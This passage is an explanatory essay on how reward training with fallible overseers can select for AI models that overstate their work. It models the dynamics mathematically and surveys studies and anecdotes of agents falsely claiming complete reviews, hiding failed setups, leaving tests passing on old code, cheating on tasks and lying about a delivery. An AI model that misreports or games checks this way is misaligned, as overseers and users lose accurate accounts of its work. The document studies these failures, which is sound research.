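This time q is the score that the output deserves and b is the overseer's error. The error is smaller than the inflation in the output if the overseer sees through some of it. Putting the sum into the gradient gives two terms:

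∇J = E[(q − q̄) ∇log π] + E[(b − b̄) ∇log π]

The terms for merit and for the overseer's error have the same form, so training reinforces outputs that the overseer overrates just as it reinforces outputs with merit. If the overseer overrates every output equally, each output's error b equals the average error b̄, so b − b̄ is zero and the error has no effect. Similarly, adding five jobs to every manager's figure would leave the ranking unchanged.

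### A failed task, reported in two ways

Suppose a model has failed to repair a computer program and must describe its work. Reporting the failure scores 0.5. The overseer misses three in four false claims of success and gives them 0.9, but catches the rest and gives them 0.1, so a false claim scores 0.7 on average. Before training, the model makes a false claim 5 per cent of the time.

A simple version of training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(ηr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With η = 1, the odds of a false claim grow by a factor of e^(0.7 − 0.5) ≈ 1.22 at each step. They start at 1 to 19 and pass even odds in about 15 steps. Real training usually takes smaller, noisier steps.

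If the overseer is right about admissions and about the false claims it catches, an admission deserves 0.5 and a false claim 0.1. The false claim's average score is 0.7, so 0.6 of that is error. A perfect overseer would give each report the score it deserves, which would multiply the odds of a false claim by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, at each step and soon get rid of such claims. The error multiplies the odds by a further e^(0.6), or 1.82, so they rise instead.

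| Steps | Equivalent penalty strength | False claims | Average reward | Average merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 28% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 51% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 74% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 96% | 0.69 | 0.12 |

A developer who plotted only the average reward would see steady improvement, although the model's accounts of its failures were getting worse.

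The second column refers to a common safeguard. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, partly so that the model goes on writing normal text. They then maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best policy under this objective has a simple formula, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces back to statistical physics and control theory:

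π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". With β = 0.05, the odds of a false claim grow by a factor of e^(0.2/0.05) = e^4, or about 55, from 1:19 to nearly 3:1. The best policy therefore makes false claims about 74 per cent of the time, the same rate as after 20 steps without a penalty. Making false claims every time would raise the average reward from 0.65 to 0.70, but also raise the penalty from 0.08 to 0.15.

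*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as belief updating, where the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. In the example, the overseer's mistakes count as evidence for the false claim. A stronger penalty would reduce false claims but also hold back real improvements, because the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

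### The same equation as natural selection

Biologists use a rule of the same form to describe selection. If a type makes up a share p of a population, its share in the next generation is p multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. The update in the example is this rule with outputs as the types, probabilities as the shares and e^(ηr) as the fitness. If 5 in 100 managers at a company counted generously, and each manager trained new ones in proportion to e^(ηr), generous counting would spread along the same curve.

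For very small steps, the rule becomes what evolutionary theorists call the replicator equation:

rate of change of π(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

The average error b therefore changes at the rate Cov(b, r), the same covariance that appears in the selection formula for managers. This equals Var(b) + Cov(b, q). In the example, Cov(b, q) is negative because false claims have less merit than admissions. At the start, Var(b) is 0.0171 and Cov(b, q) is −0.0114, so their sum is positive and the average error grows.

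*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model answers each task several times and the program compares each score with the group's average. The paper describes GRPO as "like a *natural selection*" and shows that the multiplicative update comes from maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Because the current policy changes at each step, this penalty slows the spread of the false claims but never stops it, unlike a penalty tied to the starting model.

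### Why rare habits spread slowly at first

The ordinary gradient does not follow the replicator equation exactly. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Treating each whole output as one option, the multiplicative update changes the logit of y by η(r(y) − r̄), while Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that an ordinary gradient step changes it on average by

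η × π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

The extra factor π(y) appears because the program learns only from outputs the model produces. If the model makes a false claim one time in 20, the program can reinforce it only that often.

With the ordinary gradient and the same η, the example takes about 63 steps to reach even odds, compared with 15 for the multiplicative update. If false claims started at 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the multiplicative update would need 35 steps and the ordinary gradient about 2,500. If false claims are rare enough at the start, training may therefore end before they become common.

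Natural gradient descent avoids this delay. It measures a step by how much the step changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the natural gradient gives the replicator equation exactly, and calls the ordinary gradient a "warped" version of it. Both methods eventually favour the same output, but they differ in how long a rare output takes to spread.

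Chance also affects whether training reinforces a habit. If the model answers each task eight times and makes a false claim in 5 per cent of its answers, only about a third of the groups of eight will contain a false claim. At 0.1 per cent, fewer than one group in 100 will. Rad and colleagues compare this effect with genetic drift, in which a trait becomes more or less common because of which individuals happen to reproduce. Larger groups reduce the effect of chance and make a rare habit more likely to appear.

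A habit's starting rate alone therefore doesn't predict when the habit will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) confirmed this in 325 training runs on coding tasks, where the timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the number of answers per task and the learning rate.

### Tasks that the model can do

In the example, the model had already failed, so the only choice was how to describe the failure. If the model could also solve the task, training could reinforce solving it instead of falsely claiming success.

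Suppose that the model at first solves the task 5 per cent of the time, falsely claims success 5 per cent of the time and admits failure the other 90 per cent. A real solution scores 0.9, and the other scores are as before. Under the multiplicative update, false claims rise to just over 10 per cent around the seventh step, because they score better than admissions. They then fall below 2 per cent by step 20 as real solutions become more common.

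Rad and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for an overseer who passes or fails each answer. Let J be the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass (not the average reward). If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and the overseer's mistakes only slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. An overseer who passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, so training should still work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong answers did not grow, on average, when the overseers were real but incomplete sets of software tests.

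This result is an important objection to the idea that any error by the overseer will build up, but it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If one kind of wrong answer passes more often than correct answers do, training will favour it. The result also requires the model to answer correctly at least occasionally. If the model never does, training by reward can only favour some wrong answers over others.

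Training can therefore make a model more capable while making it less honest about its failures. Suppose it first fails 40 of 100 tasks and makes a false claim about 5 per cent of those failures, or 2 tasks. After training, it fails only 10 tasks but makes a false claim about 74 per cent of them, or about 7 tasks. It now completes 90 tasks instead of 60, but it makes more than three times as many false claims.

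### How often must deception succeed?

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated when deceiving an overseer would pay. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, an uncaught deceptive one gets 6.5, and a deceptive one that the rater catches gets 1. If deception succeeds with probability s, it pays when

6.5s + 1 × (1 − s) > 6

which requires s to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

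Steinhardt concluded that serious deception might appear suddenly. A model whose deceptions succeed 90 per cent of the time would do better to be honest, but at 92 per cent it would do better to deceive whenever it could. Researchers might therefore see almost no deception while models were getting better at it, and then see a lot. He added that the change would be more gradual in practice, because the chance of success varies from one question to another.

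The formula for the best policy under a penalty shows how sharply deception could increase with skill. If deception starts at 5 per cent and β is 0.05, a model with an 88 per cent success rate would end up deceiving 0.2 per cent of the time, and one with a 95 per cent success rate would do so 83 per cent of the time. The increase is smooth, but nearly all of it happens over a small improvement in skill.

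This prediction depends heavily on how well honesty pays. In general, deception pays when

s > (h − c) / (u − c)

where h is the score for honesty, u the score for uncaught deception and c the score for deception that the overseer catches. Steinhardt's threshold is high because the honest answer is a good one. If the model has failed and an honest account of the failure gets only 3, deception pays above 36 per cent. In the example of the failed repair, the threshold is 50 per cent, and 75 per cent of false claims succeed. We should therefore expect models to cover up failures long before they are skilful enough to replace good work with deception.

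The training method can also lower the threshold above which deception is reinforced on average. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer in a group is deceptive and all the others score exactly 6, this division removes the effect of how far the deceptive answer's score is from 6. Training then reinforces an uncaught deception exactly as strongly as it discourages a caught one, so deception is reinforced on average when more than 50 per cent of deceptions go uncaught, instead of more than 91 per cent. In real groups, the other scores also vary, which restores some of the extra penalty for getting caught.

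A sudden change also requires the model to keep attempting deception. If its early attempts usually fail, training makes them rarer, and the model may hardly ever try by the time it is skilful enough to succeed. Deception would then return slowly with the ordinary gradient.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

The thresholds take the overseer's error as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how that error can arise when the overseer sees only part of the model's work and has to guess the rest.

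In the main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the graphics chip. The overseer sees only a log of messages. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a short instruction that hides error messages. It can also stop after installing the driver.

Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. Success is worth 11 points in total, and installing only the driver is worth 1. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user also dislikes the concealment. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the overseer thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the driver (1 point) or hidden a failure (−5 points), so the overseer values the result at −2.

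| What the agent does | True average value | Value as the overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors looks best because the overseer rates silence at −2 and an error message at −4. The overseer already suspects that silence can mean a hidden failure, but would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of it before honest logging looked better.

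Lang and colleagues proved a general theorem about such cases. It applies when neither the policy that looks best to the overseer nor the policy that really is best meets both standards. Compared with the policy that really is best, the one that looks best must then have at least one of two faults. It may make the overseer overestimate results by more on average, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or it may reduce the overseer's underestimates while producing worse results, which the paper calls overjustification.

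Overjustification can occur when the overseer is too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the overseer is 90 per cent sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, because trying to install CUDA as well is worth −2.5 on average. But the overseer estimates the value of stopping at −4.4, so training favours attempting an installation that will probably fail and leaving the errors visible. Simply telling raters to distrust gaps in the log could therefore replace one problem with another.

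Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if it increases the overseer's error by at least as much as it reduces the true value. In the table, hiding errors reduces the true value by 0.5 points and increases the overseer's error by 1.5 points.

The theorem identifies which policy would look best after unlimited feedback, but it doesn't show that training will find that policy. It also assumes that the overseer doesn't know how the agent behaves. If the overseer knew that the agent always hid its errors, they would take silence as a sign of failure, and hiding errors would no longer help. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic, but raters who sometimes investigated what had happened could learn some of how the agent behaves.

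### Promotion and training compared

| | Promotion on reports | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Managers' counting habits | The model's outputs on the same task |
| Who judges | Head office, using monthly figures | A rater, a reward model or an automatic test |
| What is copied | Habits, through training, imitation and appointment | Parameters, from one step to the next |
| Where habits come from | Misunderstandings, invention and recruits | Mostly pretraining on existing text |
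| How fast it works | Months or years per round | Minutes per step for a small model |

Training edits a single set of parameters. From the outside, a model in training therefore looks more like one manager who learns from praise, which would be a response to incentives, than like a company that replaces its managers. This weakens the comparison if "selection" requires that some individuals stay and others go.

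Mathematically, selection and gradient descent are more similar than they look. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts with a population of parameter settings and lets the differences between them shrink. In the limit, the covariance between trait and success becomes a gradient for a single setting. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a method that randomly changes a network and keeps or rejects each change according to its effect on performance. When the changes are very small, the average result over many runs is the same as that of gradient descent. A manager who responds to praise adjusts their own behavior, knowingly or not, whereas an outside procedure adjusts the model. Training is closer to promotion in this respect, because the model does not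 need to want the reward.

Gradient descent also assigns credit much more finely than head office can. Promoting a manager rewards all of that manager's habits, including ones that had nothing to do with the figures. The gradient instead adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the probability of the output. But the overseer often gives one score to a long output, so a false sentence at the end of good work gets the same credit as the work. Over many samples, this credit averages out for sentences that don't affect the score and aren't associated with better work. A flattering sentence that raises the score continues to be reinforced, and it spreads sooner if it tends to accompany good work, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

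Assigning credit more precisely reduces reinforcement of features that merely happened to accompany a high score, but it also selects more precisely for flattering reporting that raises the score. Comparing answers to the same task has a similar effect. Branch managers' results depend partly on which district they get, and that luck weakens selection among them. But when a model answers one task eight times, every answer faces the same difficulty. If all eight attempts fail, their outcomes are practically the same, and the scores differ mainly because of how well each answer presents the failure.

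Inheritance is also stronger in gradient descent. Trainees may pick up only half of their trainer's habits, but each training step starts with exactly the parameters that the last one produced. Later steps can still undo what earlier ones did, and training on one task can change behavior on others in ways that developers can't easily predict. If the overseer catches most false claims on easy tasks, honest reporting may carry over to hard ones, but false claims learned on hard tasks may also spread to easy ones.

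The comparison is weaker in one way, because pretraining limits what training by reward can select. Managers can deliberately invent a new way of counting, while a model in training depends on chance and the habits it already has. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares mutation in a population to an entropy bonus, an extra reward that some developers give for varied outputs. But the pretraining text already includes many flattering accounts of unfinished work, so ordinary overstatement hardly has to arise by chance.

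Gradient descent selects much faster than head office does. The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues, which used small models, averaged about 230 steps, 60,000 graded answers and 28 hours of processor time each. A habit too slight for head office ever to notice could go through hundreds of rounds of selection in a day or two.

Developers can change the reward overnight, while Wells Fargo spent years easing its sales targets. However, a new reward may take a long time to work once a habit is established. Hennes and colleagues showed this in a coin-matching game whose opponent always played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. A player trained with the ordinary gradient adapted slowly after the switch, because by then it hardly ever chose tails and so got little credit for it.

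Suppose a model makes false claims instead of admitting failure 99.9 per cent of the time, and a new overseer scores admissions 0.2 higher than false claims. The ordinary gradient would again need about 2,500 steps to bring the model back to even odds between the two. Developers can avoid the wait by going back to a copy of the model saved before the habit spread, but they lose any real skill the model has gained since.

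## What has been measured in language models?

In an early case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person two short video clips at a time and asking which came closer to the goal. A program inferred a reward from these choices, and training reinforced behaviour that scored highly on that reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot meant to grasp objects instead held its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, point out that the person saw the scene from a single angle.

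The clip was the report and a firm grip was the outcome, but the overseer couldn't tell from that angle whether the robot had a grip. The robot started with random movements, and nothing in the method required it to represent a camera or a viewer. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### Training small models on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes language models better at getting people to accept wrong answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train with a reward model. The researchers used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote short programs.

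For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people who checked the programs wrote only two or three simple tests. The rule agreed with a human judge's verdict almost as well as two human judges agreed with each other.

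The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers and programs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rated arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
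| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so better answers explain almost none of the rise in approval. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions alone can't explain the judges' results. In the first setting, judges did worse than chance after the model was trained.

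The judges' comments help explain how this happened. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent. It supported one of them with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited these as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote before training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. They were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their tests. In one example, the program from the trained model passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the earlier program passed 58 per cent, yet only the earlier program failed the judges' tests.

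Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so this comparison is the study's best evidence that the overseer's errors caused the change.

The programming result is less surprising than the others, since a wrong program can obviously still pass the two easy tests that the reward was based on. The models were far weaker than today's, and a stronger model on the same tasks might have improved its answers instead. Wen and colleagues also found that a method for detecting deliberate sabotage failed on their trained model, which is relevant to whether its behaviour counts as deception.

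### Reviews that skipped files

Newer studies mostly examine agents, which are models that can open files, run commands and work through many steps without help. The software that runs an agent keeps a transcript of everything the agent does, so a researcher can check the agent's report against the transcript.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used such transcripts to measure overclaims. A model overclaims when it says it did work that its own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this definition requires no judgment about the model's intent or the quality of the rest of its work.

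The OverclaimBench test has five tasks. An agent must turn a software team's backlog into a plan, check a collection of mathematical proofs, or carry out one of three code reviews. Every tested model can take in all of a task's files at once. The researchers planted one to four defects in each task, then gave each task 20 times to each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files.

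| Review and report | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents therefore left 67.9 per cent of the reviews incomplete, and 80.4 per cent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. If none of the reports on the 366 complete reviews mentioned a gap, then 63 per cent of all reports that mentioned no gap were for incomplete reviews. As with the Army's training forms, most reports described the work as complete, so they were little help in telling complete reviews from incomplete ones.

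Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. But agents that admitted skipping files missed even more. Agents reported a defect 83 per cent of the time when they had seen all the lines that revealed it, and 2 per cent of the time when they hadn't. The harm therefore comes from the skipped reading, and the false claim stops the user from finding out. The figures pool five tasks. Admissions were relatively common in the proof review, where defects were hard to spot, so pooling exaggerates how much worse the honest agents did.

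Within both the Claude and the GPT families, more capable models that left a gap were about as likely as weaker ones to hide or deny it. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further trials in which they either required agents to pass parts of the work to helper agents or forbade it. Requiring helpers led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, came with misleading reports.

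The exact rates apply only to demanding tasks of this kind. The researchers built large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### Reports from everyday programming

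A test built to produce overclaims doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents. They drew 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions and compared each with the record of the agent's earlier actions. They found that 162 reports (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

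Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted it was wrong. Of the 339 false claims they could classify, 69 per cent overstated how far the work had succeeded. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. In another, an agent said its repair would ensure that a database's tables existed, but the repair discarded every instruction for creating them because each one began with a comment.

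These are seldom pure inventions. The agent in the first case had done most of the work, just as the generous branch manager had started the boiler. The 69 per cent figure may overstate how strongly errors favour the agent, because users challenge a report when something turns out not to work but have little reason to complain if an agent did more than it reported. Some errors don't make the agent look better, as when one agent miscounted a to-do list and reported 14 pending items instead of ten. To measure this bias properly, researchers would have to count overstatements and understatements in a random sample of reports.

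Some false reports may come from agents failing to detect their own errors. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run parts of a fictional company's business software. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. One agent, told to buy only from American suppliers, picked them by looking for words such as "American" and "Northern" in their names, even though the database recorded each supplier's country. The software stops a program that contains a coding error but does not flag an order that breaks company policy. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that agents have learned to treat a task as complete once their code runs.

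This resembles surrogation, in which a manager mistakes the measure for the goal. Surrogation is a less plausible explanation when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, because the agent's record contains no sign of the file's contents. Even then, the agent may have failed to check its record, as a person may sincerely misremember.

### What tests of finished models leave open

All these tests examine models after training, so they show that models often inflate their reports, but not how the models came to do so. Similarly, the Chinese mayors' exaggerated figures did not prove that promotion had selected for exaggeration.

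Training by reward is one possible cause. Smyth and colleagues think graders may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that discloses a gap, but they did not test this. Alternatively, they suggest, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have earned the same reward every time, and a difference between them would have appeared only later, when users set longer and more tedious tasks.

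That explanation conflicts with the selection argument. If no report in training was inflated, then inflation did not vary (Var(b) = 0), and training could not have selected for it. The misleading reports would instead come from how the model extended its habits to new situations. Alternatively, the model may have learned to overstate its work from human writing during pretraining, before any overseer scored it.

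To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model from before and after training by reward. Ideally, they would train the model twice, once with an overseer who checks the record and once with one who reads only the report. Wen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with their small models. For the largest commercial models, only the developers have the necessary copies.

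### What happened during training

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, a model it released in 2025, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's explanation is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess because the company knows how it trained the model, but an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment.

*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents can build training tasks for other models, records what a faulty automatic check did in one case. One agent built a task in which the model in training had to deliver some audio clips by an approved route and report accurately on the delivery. In two separate attempts, the model tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the software refused. In one attempt the model apologised for the error, and in the other it told the user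 that it had delivered the clips.

In both attempts, the model later obtained permission, completed a proper delivery and earned the full reward. The automatic check covered the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state of the system, but not the conversation, so the attempt with the false claim scored the same as the one with the honest reply.

If every attempt at the task earns the full reward, the policy-gradient rule leaves the model unchanged, because no attempt scores above the average. If other attempts fail, training reinforces both successful ones equally, including the false claim in one of them. Either way, the lie earns the same reward as the apology, so how common such claims become depends on chance and on what the model learns from other tasks. This is a single case, which Huang and colleagues chose to illustrate a bad check, and they did not measure whether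 false claims became more frequent.

In their review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues describe two other cases in which models learned to add praise. One model, trained to predict what a software tool would return, began inserting assurances of success into its predictions. A judging model gave it higher scores, although the predictions were no more accurate. The other model, an assistant, called its own answers helpful or perfect, and its developers responded with a rule against judging its own performance. Because the first model was predicting a tool's output rather than describing its own work, it had no failure to cover up. Among the published cases, it is about the closest to inflation that spread only because it scored well.

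In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences by writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In one of their methods, a model wrote several versions, the audience picked the one it liked best, and training continued on the winners. This is close to promoting managers on the results they report, since the audience saw only the message.

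After training, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more. This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. These are relative increases, so even the largest could start from a low level. Language models also played the audience, and real customers might be harder or easier to fool. But El and Zou compared models before and after training, so their results are evidence about the effect of training, which OverclaimBench cannot provide.

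### Greenblatt's "apparent-success-seeking"

Greenblatt's argument of April 2026 starts from a pattern he saw while using such models. He calls it "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to appear to do well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of actually doing well.

In Greenblatt's most detailed example, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different design and test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it replied that it had not.

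In a similar case, an agent setting up computers saw error messages showing that the setup had failed, but reported that the job was done. Another agent merged several solutions to a problem and described them to the user without making clear that one was blatantly cheating. Both agents had this information when the user asked, but had left it out of their reports.

Greenblatt noticed that models tended to skip the hard parts of a task that a program could not easily check. He guesses that training had rewarded them for leaving out work that might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. He also suspects that training separately rewarded stopping early. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text, as if training had penalised attempts that ran too long. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, the agent sometimes said it was short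 of time, although he had set no time limit.

He tried using separate copies of the model as reviewers. They helped, but they sometimes concluded from an agent's write-up that a failed task had succeeded, and runs that cheated tended to accomplish less while looking better. Redwood Research also published his impression that cheating becomes more common when he runs many attempts and keeps the best, though he adds that this may be partly because he does so on larger tasks.

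Selection would produce that pattern without any further training. Suppose one attempt in ten cheats, and a cheating attempt always looks best to the reviewer. If the reviewer chooses from eight attempts, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.9⁸, so the reviewer will pick a cheating attempt about 57 per cent of the time, even though each attempt still has only a one-in-ten chance of cheating.

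His evidence is limited because it comes mostly from his own work with two models, on unusually difficult tasks that he often left running unsupervised, and he gives few counts. He also admits that some of the failures might be honest mistakes by models that were not capable enough. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent overstated its work less.

Anthropic's own assessments were much more favourable. The company called the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt replied that companies improve what they measure, and that problems could persist on harder tasks that their tests don't cover. He also pointed out that the new model still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. Readers' replies mostly supported his observations. One added that AI agents in AI Village,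 a public experiment, had cheated in a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed.

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues designed partly for this purpose, supplies some of the counts that his argument lacked. Its results also complicate his view that the problem is worst where work is hard to check. Anyone with the transcript can easily check whether an agent opened a file, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The problem may depend on whether overseers usually look at the record, not on how hard it is to look.

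Greenblatt forecast about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would practically disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

### Copying from earlier work

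A habit can also spread when one agent takes over a project from another. In the same Redwood Research post, Greenblatt writes that models tend to go along with what they find in a project. If the earlier work is careless or misleading, they behave worse themselves, and exaggerated write-ups can convince them that the work went well.

This would be inheritance by imitation, as when a new banker at Wells Fargo learned from colleagues how to manipulate customer information. But the evidence is one user's impression, without counts. To test it, researchers could give agents the same task with and without showing them a teammate's cheat. If agents copied the cheat only when the overseer had accepted it, the copying would be partly a response to incentives. A cheat could spread through a team even when the overseer catches it if agents also copied cheats that the overseer had rejected.

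An agent normally starts a new session with the same parameters as before, so a habit it copied from a teammate should disappear when the session ends. But notes and reports left in the project can pass the habit on to the next agent. Later training can also pass it on if developers use transcripts in which the cheat succeeded.

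## Is it deception if nobody intends it?

An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has made a false report. Whether it has also deceived somebody depends on what deception means. Many philosophers define it by the speaker's intention, while people who study animal signals tend to define it by what a signal does and why it persists.

### Definitions that require an intention

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Edwin Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner thinks this is untrue, so by the traditional definition he is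 lying, even though the comrade happens to be there. Conversely, the branch manager who wrongly reports 55 finished jobs is not lying, because the manager believes the figure.

People can deceive without lying, by making a true statement or no statement at all. In one of Mahon's examples, a man asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that the former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. She has not lied, but she may well be trying to deceive. If she had given the same answer only because the illness was on her mind, it could have left the same false impression, but on the traditional view she would not have deceived anyone. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception for AI systems that also requires an intention.

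Not all philosophers are so strict. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin's remark that deception "can be inadvertent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a dispute over whether deception must aim to create a false belief or can aim to keep someone from a true one. This dispute matters when an agent skips half the files and doesn't mention it.

### Definitions based on effects

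A hoverfly is harmless but looks like a wasp, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave it alone. The fly doesn't intend to fool them, but its stripes mislead birds, and hoverflies have stripes today because the stripes misled birds in the past. On a functional definition, that is enough for deception. Philosophers who have worked out definitions of this kind include Brian Skyrms, and Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte. The history matters because many things mislead people without deceiving them. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high misleads everyone who looks at it, but it is inaccurate rather than deceptive, because nobody keeps it for misleading people.

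Jacob Steinhardt used a functional definition suited to training in his 2023 calculation of when deception is rewarded. By this definition, a model deceives if it fools its supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns a higher or equal reward. The definition includes equal rewards, so it could cover the false claim about delivering audio clips, even though training did not favour that lie over the honest apology.

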